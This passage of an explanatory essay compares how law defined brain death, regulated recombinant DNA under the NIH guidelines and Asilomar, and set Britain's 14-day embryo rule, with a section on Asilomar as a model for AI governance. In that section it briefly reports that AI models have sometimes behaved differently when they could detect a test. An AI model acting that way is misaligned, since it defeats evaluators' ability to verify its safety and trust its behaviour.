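Critics replied that some of the patients might have been misdiagnosed and that the rest were very rare. Bernat and Eelco Wijdicks called them "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues (2024) partly supplied one in *Taking the pulse of brain death*, which pooled 47 articles covering 1,610 patients who remained on support after the diagnosis. Survival averaged 8.0 days and ranged from 1.6 hours to 19.5 years. They found nine misdiagnoses. Eight of these patients still had a fatal prognosis, but the other, a newborn, recovered fully. No patient whose body survived for a week or more recovered.

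These figures are reassuring for a family that wants to know whether there is any hope, but they do little to support the integration theory. Doctors rarely give such patients intensive treatment for long, so the average is weak evidence of how long their bodies could last. And because the theory holds that the body must fall apart without a brain, even a handful of bodies that did not fall apart count against it.

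In 2008 another presidential body, the President's Council on Bioethics, accepted much of this. Its report, *Controversies in the Determination of Death*, called the idea that the brain integrates the vital functions a "false assumption" and set out two positions. One, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, was that nobody knows whether these patients are dead, so doctors should treat them as living. Doctors could still switch off a ventilator when treatment was futile, but surgeons could not take organs while the heart was beating.

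Most of the Council preferred the other position, which kept the existing standard but justified it in a new way. On this account, an organism stays alive by interacting with its surroundings. It must be open to the world, able to act on it, and driven by need to do so. Breathing is the basic example, since the body takes in air because it needs air. A patient who is awake but paralysed and on a ventilator is still open to the world, and so counts as alive. A patient with no consciousness and no drive to breathe no longer interacts with the world in this way, and so counts as dead.

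This theory fits the cases better, but it was clearly built to fit them. The report describes the aim as a better rationale "for continuing to use the neurological standard". It is also not obvious why breathing counts as the work of the whole organism and fighting an infection does not. A good reason can be found late, but forty years after the Harvard committee, the Council was still more confident in the neurological standard than in any argument for it.

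### What the statute requires and what doctors test

The Act refers to "all functions of the entire brain". At the bedside, doctors test for consciousness, brain-stem reflexes and any effort to breathe. They do not test the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hormones, including one that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Many patients who meet every test for brain death keep their water balance, which suggests that their hypothalamus is still working. American neurologists issued guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023. The latest version allows doctors to declare death even if the hypothalamus is still working.

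| Function | Literal wording of the Act | Harvard criteria, 1968 | US guidelines, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Must be gone | Must be gone | Must be gone |
| Breathing and brain-stem reflexes | Must be gone | Must be gone | Must be gone |
| Electrical activity in the cortex | Arguably must be gone | EEG advised if available | No EEG required |
| Hormone control by the hypothalamus | Must be gone | Not tested | May continue |
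| Spinal reflexes | Not a brain function | Usually gone | May continue |

A patient can be dead by accepted medical standards but alive on a literal reading of the legal definition, which requires the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain. This conflict arose in Nevada in 2015, when the father of a student named Aden Hailu challenged her diagnosis of brain death. The state's supreme court sent the case back because nobody had shown that the medical guidelines measured all functions of the entire brain. Hailu's heart stopped before the lower court could decide, and in 2017 the legislature wrote the guidelines into the statute.

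Some countries avoid the difficulty by setting a less demanding standard. Indian law requires only the death of the brain stem, which a board of four doctors certifies after two sets of tests, six hours apart for adults (Mehta, 2026, *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines*). A patient there can therefore be declared dead while the hypothalamus still works.

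### Jahi McMath's two death certificates

New Jersey departs furthest from the uniform rule. If a patient has a religious objection to brain death, doctors there cannot declare death until the heart and breathing stop.

In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared Jahi McMath brain dead. She was thirteen and had bled heavily after throat surgery. California issued a death certificate, but her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive. She went through puberty on a ventilator. Her heart stopped in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

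Truog cites McMath's case as an example of how long a body can survive after brain death. Shewmon examined McMath, studied videos and records, and came to believe that before she died she no longer met the criteria for brain death and was minimally conscious. If Shewmon is right, McMath's case shows that the diagnosis can be wrong or reversible, and it isn't evidence for Truog's point. No hospital repeated the full set of tests, so the disagreement is unlikely to end.

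### The revision that stalled

In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission began revising the Act. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), the drafting committee had to decide, among other things, what to do about the hypothalamus and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Loss of function is irreversible if nobody could restore it, and permanent if it will not return by itself and nobody is going to try to restore it. Permanence is much easier to establish. For example, doctors could sometimes restart a donor's heart after it has been still for a few minutes but have agreed not to, so the loss is permanent but not irreversible.

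One proposal would have replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing, and permanent loss of brain-stem reflexes. These criteria are close to what doctors test. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that somebody in a coma has brain activity and is by definition alive. Right-to-life and disability groups also filed comments. Broadly, neurologists wanted to bring the statute into line with the tests, while many of their opponents wanted to change the tests instead or to stop treating brain death as death.

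The committee paused its work in 2023 without scheduling another meeting. In *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), its leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, still saw a need for an update but had found no wording that would be broadly accepted. They observed that revising an established statute involves different hurdles from drafting one where little law exists, much as Collingridge would have expected. *The Enigma of Brain Death* (2025), a commentary on Clinton's history, attributes the failure to the science, saying that once the commissioners learned that a body could live for years after the diagnosis, they could not agree on what the diagnosis meant.

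Clinton concludes that a successful revision will need a firmer commitment to philosophical principles. Such a commitment seems unlikely to help get one passed. The 1980 drafters succeeded by leaving the principles out, and the recent committee, with more than a hundred observers, could not agree even on what it called "mid-level principles".

### Texas in 2026

With the Act unchanged, the argument has gone back to the courts. On Memorial Day 2026, relatives pulled two-year-old Annelise Camp from a hotel swimming pool, and doctors at Texas Children's Hospital put her on a ventilator. Three days later, after the doctors recommended testing for brain death, her parents went to court to prevent the test. Families who sue usually contest a diagnosis that doctors have already made, but the Camps tried to prevent one, since an untested patient remains legally alive.

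Texas does not require consent for the tests, but a judge granted a temporary injunction. The hospital had contacted 36 others about a transfer. Thirty-five refused, and the last wanted the tests done first, according to KTBB's *Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026). The family eventually moved her to a hospital in New Orleans. She died in August after her breathing tube was removed (Ma, *Houston area girl at center of brain death testing debate has died*, 2026), and the dispute ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

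The Act's older standard for death is also in question. In one method of retrieving organs, surgeons wait for the heart to stop, declare death, and then use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs while blocking it from the brain. Restarting circulation is at least awkward when death was declared because circulation had irreversibly ended. In November, Stein (2026) reported in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* on new guidelines meant to protect donors in such procedures, and on bioethicists' continuing doubts.

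### How far the agreement goes

There is a strong case for calling brain death a success. It gave surgeons a legal source of beating hearts for transplant, and it let hospitals stop treatment when they had no other accepted way to do so. Most states quickly adopted the same text. Thumma and colleagues estimate that the brain standard accounts for less than half of one per cent of American deaths, and only a few of those diagnoses end up in court.

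Others regard brain death as a policy choice presented as a finding. Drabiak and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* that some legal scholars call it a legal fiction, a useful bright line that the law treats as true. The history of its origins mostly supports them. The Harvard committee began with concerns about hospital beds and organs, and Kansas legislated because a transplant programme asked it to. Capron answers that a choice need not be arbitrary if it rests on the best reading of the biology. That defence was fair in 1981 but has weakened as understanding of the biology has changed.

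Presenting the choice as a finding left the rule open to challenge by new evidence. If legislatures had said openly that permanent loss of consciousness and breathing was enough to end a person's legal protection, Shewmon's patients would not have undermined the rule. It is unclear whether any legislature would have voted for that in 1970.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, Tony Rost contrasts statutes declaring AI non-sentient with sounder laws, and writes that "legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement". This is about half right for death. Doctors broadly agree that a patient correctly diagnosed as brain-dead will never wake up or breathe again, and the survival data support them. They have never agreed as broadly that the patient is dead. In 1968 the Harvard committee could say only that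 responsible medical opinion was "ready to adopt" its criteria. In a 2025 commentary on Drabiak's article, DeCock and Feikles wrote that the chief issue in the debate was still whether patients declared dead in this way are actually dead.

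## Recombinant DNA: rules made before any known harm, then relaxed

Scientists asked for rules on recombinant DNA before the technique had harmed anyone. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued the rules in 1976, rewrote them in 1978, and then amended them about every three months for several years. Nearly all the later changes loosened them. By contrast, Americans have been unable to agree on a revision of their legal definition of death.

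### Splicing genes into a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A scientist uses an enzyme to cut open plasmids and to cut up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog. When the scientist mixes the two, some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist puts these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The added DNA is less than a thousandth of the total, but a bacterium with the right human gene can produce insulin.

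In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some newborn laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, and then into laboratory workers. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. Berg put off further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

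### From a letter to a set of rules

In June 1973, researchers at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire heard that it was now fairly easy to join DNA from very different sources. They voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy's president that scientists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and suggested setting up a committee to study the problem. The participants also voted, by a narrow majority, to publish the letter.

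The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, or that linked DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique, so the request covered their own work too. The moratorium was voluntary, and apparently everyone observed it.

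The signatories also asked for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the press, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), concluded that most work could resume if scientists matched their precautions to the estimated risk. It said that precautions should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, and that a few experiments should still wait, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

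This statement was not binding. On 23 June 1976 NIH (1976) announced guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. A university that broke them could lose its grants. These binding rules came three years after the New Hampshire conference.

### How the guidelines worked

The guidelines gave each permitted experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. There were four physical levels:

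- **P1:** the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- **P2:** safety cabinets for certain operations, and other extra precautions.
- **P3:** lower air pressure in the whole laboratory than outside, so that air flows in and not out.
- **P4:** airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with airlocks, and showers on the way out.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 was ordinary *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, until only about one bacterium in a hundred million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm the weakness of an EK2 strain.

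Suppose that early in 1977 a scientist wanted to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and put the fragments into *E. coli*. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment because nobody could predict which genes a particular bacterium would receive. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists primate DNA as the most hazardous, since its genes might function in humans and primate tissue might contain viruses that infect them. SV40, a monkey virus, had already reached millions of people through contaminated polio vaccine, though with no sign of harm. The experiment therefore needed either P4 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so the scientist would have to find one of the few P4 laboratories. For DNA from monkey embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses, P3 and EK2 would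 be enough.

Other shotgun experiments had lower requirements:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |

This was a proxy test. Nobody had measured the danger of putting monkey DNA in a bacterium, so the NIH used the animal's closeness to humans as a measurable substitute. The guidelines made exceptions where the proxy was obviously poor, such as for a frog that makes a strong poison. Singer describes the hazards as "conjectural and speculative", and this was the stated reason for setting the containment levels high and reviewing them every year.

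The NIH also banned some experiments. Scientists could not, for example, splice the genes for botulinum toxin or snake venom, or deliberately release any recombinant organism into the environment.

### Cambridge acts and Congress does not

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additional restrictions. The council agreed the next month and made this the law of the city. Unlike the NIH, it could bind private companies. Talbot lists five other towns and two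 states that passed similar laws. (The National Library of Medicine's history reports that none of the state or local proposals became law, which is a mistake.)

Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the proposals ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to a total ban until the risks had been studied. Four committees held extensive hearings, and the federal agencies wanted a law extending the guidelines to industry. Two major bills, one in each house, got through committee, but neither reached the floor. By late 1977 some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium were telling legislators that their fears had been exaggerated and that a special law would only hold back research.

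### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The most influential evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. To start an epidemic, a bacterium needs several traits that work together, such as the ability to settle in the gut and survive the body's defences. K-12 had lost some of these traits over decades in the laboratory.

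NIH scientists also tested a risk close to the one that had originally worried Berg. In 1979 a group including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin reported giving mice *E. coli* that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Almost none of the mice became infected, and the virus itself was far more dangerous than the bacteria carrying its DNA.

The NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain scientists used in about 80 per cent of experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) estimated that scientists could by then do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory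 committee rejected this in 1982, voting 17 to 3 for simpler guidelines that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The Falmouth evidence justified less confidence than it produced. It concerned one strain and was mostly expert judgement about what was already known. The absence of accidents before 1978 was also weak evidence, because the experiments had taken place under strict containment. Better evidence came after the NIH relaxed the rules, when thousands of laboratories did the same work with ordinary precautions and no outbreak followed.

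The strict rules delayed some American research. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that two European groups gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while American scientists could not do it. But the NIH could correct its rules quickly. From 1978, anyone could propose a change, and the NIH published each proposal for comment at least thirty days before its committee considered it in public. This was a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because the NIH could act on little knowledge and revise its rules later, whereas a statute would have been much harder to loosen.

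### What the rules left out

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding, so it could not enforce them against companies that took none. In 1979 its advisory committee voted by nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory rules for institutions without NIH funding. The responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme instead. Companies could submit their plans for review, but the NIH could not punish those that ignored its advice. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the NIH was endorsing projects it had no authority over. The committee began reviewing companies' plans for large-scale production in 1979 but had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981.

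Companies did have reasons to comply. If someone sued, a court would probably have treated the guidelines as the standard of care, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH. Still, Britain avoided the gap by using its workplace safety law, and from 1978 required both companies and universities to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

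Compliance was uncertain even where the rules were binding. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Officials knew of only three violations by 1981, none of them dangerous, but they relied heavily on institutions to report their own violations.

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. In 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to make them, but decided that the international convention of 1972 already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that convention and was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. Defectors later revealed that the programme included genetic engineering. The committee's confidence in the convention was misplaced, although an American funding rule could not have stopped the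 Soviet work.

Asilomar gave some attention to ethics, although it is often accused of ignoring the subject. "Ethical and legal concerns" was one of five subjects on the programme, and in one session the few lawyers present pressed the scientists on them. But the organisers wanted to concentrate on safety, and so did the NIH, whose director said that it was not addressing possible future uses such as altering human genes. The Office of Technology Assessment thought such questions might have been premature, but noted that the federal government had still not formally considered them in 1981. The agreement that followed the relaxations was therefore that the experiments were safe, and it did not cover what people should use them for.

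### A patent on a bacterium

On 16 June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that a living thing could be patented as an invention. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, had developed a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil and might help to clean up spills. The patent examiner had accepted his claims to the method but rejected his claim to the bacterium itself.

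Chakrabarty did not splice genes, although many people remember his case as one about gene splicing. He let bacteria pass plasmids to one another by mating, as they do in nature, until one strain held several. The NIH guidelines banned the release of recombinant organisms into the environment, but they covered only DNA that scientists had joined outside a living cell. They therefore did not apply to his bacterium, even though it was intended for use on oil slicks.

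American patent law covers any new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter". Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the relevant distinction was between products of nature and human inventions, whether or not they were alive. Chakrabarty's bacterium had a combination of plasmids found in no natural bacterium, so he had made something new. This let the majority decide the case without discussing whether anyone should own a form of life. Farmers already owned particular animals, but a patent gives its holder control over everybody else's copies for a limited time.

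Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought Congress had already decided that ordinary patents did not cover living things. It had passed special laws in 1930 and 1970 to protect new plant varieties, which would have been unnecessary if ordinary patents covered them, and it had expressly excluded bacteria from the second law. Burger replied that the general patent law was worded broadly enough to include living things. He told critics who feared genetic research to take their case to Congress.

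It is easier to decide whether humans made something than whether anyone should own it, but the test of human making has needed revision. The US Patent Office granted a patent on a genetically altered mouse in 1988, and Canada's Supreme Court refused one on the same mouse in 2002, by five votes to four. In 2011 Congress barred patents on human organisms. Two years later the US Supreme Court held in *Myriad* that isolating a gene from the body does not make it an invention, though an edited copy made in a laboratory can be one.

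### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have borrowed Asilomar's name and setting. In 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers met there to discuss the long-term effects of their work. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a larger conference there and published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. It included only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Unlike the original Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, this one had weapons on its agenda, and one principle calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

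The 2017 principles are much less specific than the 1975 statement. The biologists had listed types of experiment and the precautions for each, so a funder could turn their recommendations into rules. Under the AI principles, developers should cooperate on safety and strictly control systems that improve themselves, but the principles do not specify which systems need which controls. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic came closer to the biologists' approach when it adopted AI Safety Levels, under which more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. It modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which closely resemble P1 to P4. Laws that base duties on the computing power used in training also rely on a proxy for danger.

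In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, under the title The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The meeting was mainly about biology, but AI was one of its themes because AI can now help design proteins and other biological molecules. The programme also covered biological weapons.

Berg gave one of the best reasons to doubt that the model will transfer. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he recalled that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now work for companies with commercial interests to protect. He was writing about biology, but the point is stronger for AI, where private companies build the most advanced systems. The NIH's main power was over grants, so its rules were weakest for private companies.

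Containment is also harder to verify for AI. A biologist can count how many weakened bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and bacteria behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. AI models have sometimes behaved differently when they could detect a test, and a copied model file keeps all its abilities.

Others object to who was in charge. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argued in *Remembering the Future* (2015) that the usual story of Asilomar encourages people to believe that science leads and law can only follow, which lets scientists decide which risks count and when the public should hear about them. In Cambridge, a board of residents with no training in the subject reached a workable rule in a few months, which suggests that there was an alternative.

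The scientists who signed the 1974 letter could not have known how the tests would turn out. One of them, James Watson, came to regret signing, and opponents of early AI rules can conclude that the experts frightened themselves over nothing. The signatories' caution did fairly little harm, though, because the NIH relaxed the rules so quickly. Relaxing them was easy in one respect, since the scientists who had to follow them wanted them loosened. If a laboratory worker had fallen ill in 1979, the NIH would have had to tighten the rules against the wishes of many of the same scientists, and it is unclear whether the agency could have done so as fast.

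## Human embryos outside the body: the 14-day rule and definitions that new techniques escaped

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Clinics were soon creating more embryos than they could transfer, and scientists wanted to study the rest. British law gave some protection to an embryo in the womb but had no rules for one in a dish.

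The NIH had kept its recombinant DNA rules in guidelines that it could rewrite every few months. Britain put its embryo rules in an Act of Parliament, with a fixed 14-day limit on research and a definition of "embryo". The limit is still in force, but the definition failed in court after eleven years.

### The question the Warnock committee set aside

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on the subject. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one research embryologist. Their findings were published as the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), better known as the Warnock report. The committee saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast and too extensively" where the public had not reached a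 consensus. It recommended new laws anyway, because there were either no laws on these matters or only laws designed for other circumstances.

Some witnesses told the committee that a human embryo has the same right to life as a child. Others thought it was a collection of cells with no prospects unless it implanted in a womb. The committee declined to say when a person begins, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. It asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo, and agreed that an embryo should have "a special status" below that of a child.

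The special status meant that scientists would need a licence to do research on embryos, and could get one only if the research could not be done with animals or other material. Unlicensed use would be a crime. Nobody would own an embryo, although a couple who had stored one could decide what happened to it. On the bundle view, these rules would give the embryo a few protections without personhood.

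Only nine of the sixteen members favoured the full proposal. Three opposed all research that would destroy embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research.

### Why fourteen days

About 14 or 15 days after fertilisation, a thickened line of cells called the primitive streak appears on the small disc from which the body will grow. It sets the body's head-to-tail axis. Occasionally two streaks form on the same disc and produce identical twins. This is the last stage at which an embryo can twin, so nobody can say before then whether it will become one individual or two.

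The committee had a range of limits to choose from:

| Proposed limit | Stage of development | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Implantation in the womb would begin | Several groups |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation would be complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | The nervous system starts to develop | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
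| A few days before day 22 | The tube that becomes the spinal cord is about to close | People who thought only pain mattered |

The Warnock Committee chose 14 days but did not claim to have discovered a boundary. It said that development was continuous and that no stage mattered more than another, but that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The rule uses an embryo's age in days as a proxy for its moral status. Brain death is also a status determined by a test, but its defenders usually presented the test as a finding about when life ends.

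Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning an odd reason for such an important rule, since no individual will develop from an embryo in a research laboratory. It adds that many people support the limit because they wrongly believe the primitive streak is the start of the nervous system. The first objection is a good one, but the committee did not rely on twinning alone. It described the streak as one reference point and noted that 14 days also suited people who wanted the limit set at the end of implantation.

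Warnock defended the 14-day limit on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector could enforce this limit much more easily than one based on when the nervous system starts to function, because nobody knew when that was. The limit also did not restrict scientists' work at the time, since they could not keep an embryo alive that long.

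### From a near-ban to the 1990 Act

The report was unpopular with many voters. In February 1985 an MP presented the last batch of a petition to protect human embryos, which had gathered two million signatures in under two months. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, the petition was the largest since the Chartist petitions for voting rights in the 1830s and 1840s. The same day, MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but it later ran out of parliamentary time.

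Five years later the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. In the meantime scientists had set up a voluntary licensing body, patients had campaigned, and IVF had become familiar. The Warnock committee had thought it would be a considerable time before doctors could test embryos for inherited disease, but a London team reported the first pregnancies from tested embryos four days before the vote. If the government had legislated quickly in 1985, Parliament might well have banned the work that made the testing possible.

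The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. Legislation came more slowly than the rules on brain death or recombinant DNA, but the 14-day limit was well ahead of the science. The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research. No licence could permit keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appeared, and the Act treated the streak as having appeared by 14 days after the eggs and sperm were mixed.

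### "Where fertilisation is complete"

The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and included an egg in the process of fertilisation. This wording was meant to settle when protection began. Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 1990 vol 516 cc1053-115* (1990) records the Lord Chancellor moving it after an earlier debate about the period just after eggs and sperm are mixed.

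The Act also contained a ban on cloning. The Warnock report had discussed a technique for replacing the nucleus of a fertilised egg, the part that holds most of its DNA, with a nucleus from an adult's cell. Parliament therefore made it an offence to replace the nucleus of a cell in an embryo.

In February 1997 scientists in Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, cloned by a different method. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep's udder, and used electricity to start its development. This involved no fertilisation, and it did not replace the nucleus of an embryo, because no embryo existed until the two cells fused. On a literal reading, using this method on human cells would fall outside both the definition and the ban.

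In 1997, the government's lawyers advised that courts would look to the purpose of the Act and treat cloned embryos as covered. Ministers relied on this advice. They wanted the HFEA to license cloning for medical research and to prevent cloned babies by refusing licences. The Pro-Life Alliance opposed both kinds of cloning and went to court to establish that the Act regulated neither. It hoped that Parliament would then have to step in and ban both (Pattinson and Kind, 2017, *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning and statutory interpretation*).

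On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance. He accepted that a cloned embryo would naturally be called an embryo, but held that it could not be one "where fertilisation is complete". Anyone in Britain could now, without a licence, clone a human embryo and try to bring it to birth. An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was already promising to clone babies. On 25 November an American company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had cloned human embryos, though they had stopped growing at six cells.

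By then the government had introduced an emergency bill, which the House of Lords debated the next day. The bill made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The minister, Lord Hunt, said the government had left the word "cloning" out of the bill because it meant different things to different people in a fast-moving field. The debate, in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), was bad-tempered. Peers had a single day for all the bill's stages. Baroness Knight complained that a former Attorney General, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the HFEA had all warned the government about the gap. She also pointed out that the bill would not stop anybody creating cloned embryos or putting them in an animal or an artificial womb, and that it still did not define an embryo.

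Her criticisms were accurate, but the bill prevented the one outcome nearly everybody wanted to avoid. It became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment.

### Reading the Act by its purpose

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Crane on 18 January 2002. It read extra words into the definition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only if the embryo was produced by fertilisation. The House of Lords agreed with the result in March 2003, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). Lord Bingham held that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body. It had not deliberately left out those made without fertilisation, because it did not know they could be made. The words about fertilisation only fixed when an embryo made in the usual way came under the Act.

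Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* calls Bingham's claim about Parliament's ignorance "complete rubbish". The Warnock report had discussed parthenogenesis, in which an egg develops without sperm, but dismissed it as impossible in humans for the foreseeable future. So legislators had heard of the idea and had reason to think it could not happen, which is close to what Bingham said.

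A more serious objection is that the judges rewrote the statute. *Applying Laws Across Time*, a 2024 article on how courts apply old laws to new things, argues that a phrase about completed fertilisation could not be stretched to cover an embryo created without fertilisation. The law lords avoided a frightening gap in the law by treating the Act as though it were worded differently, and they called this interpretation. The phrase's origin supports Bingham more than the article allows, because the Lord Chancellor added it to deal with timing. But people need to be able to tell what is a crime by reading a criminal statute, and a scientist who read this one in December 2001 would reasonably have agreed with Crane.

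The ruling also left gaps. The 14-day clock started when eggs and sperm were mixed, so it never started for a cloned embryo. The Act required consent from people who gave eggs or sperm, but not from a person whose skin cell was used for cloning. The judges expected the HFEA to impose equivalent conditions in its licences. Pattinson and Kind think a bolder reading of "fertilisation" and "gametes" could have closed these gaps without relying on the regulator.

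In 2008 Parliament repealed the emergency Act and redefined an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The 14 days now run from the start of whichever process scientists use. The new definition covers cloning, but it is circular because it uses the word "embryo" to define an embryo.

### Reaching the limit

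In 2016, one team in Britain and one in the United States reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They stopped because of the 14-day rule, which for the first time was preventing experiments that scientists could probably do.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop on whether to reconsider the 14-day rule. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* quotes the Council's former chair as doubting that Parliament would change the law without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case". Scientists have since made that case. They can study tissue from terminated pregnancies after about day 28, but they can see little of the two weeks before that, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

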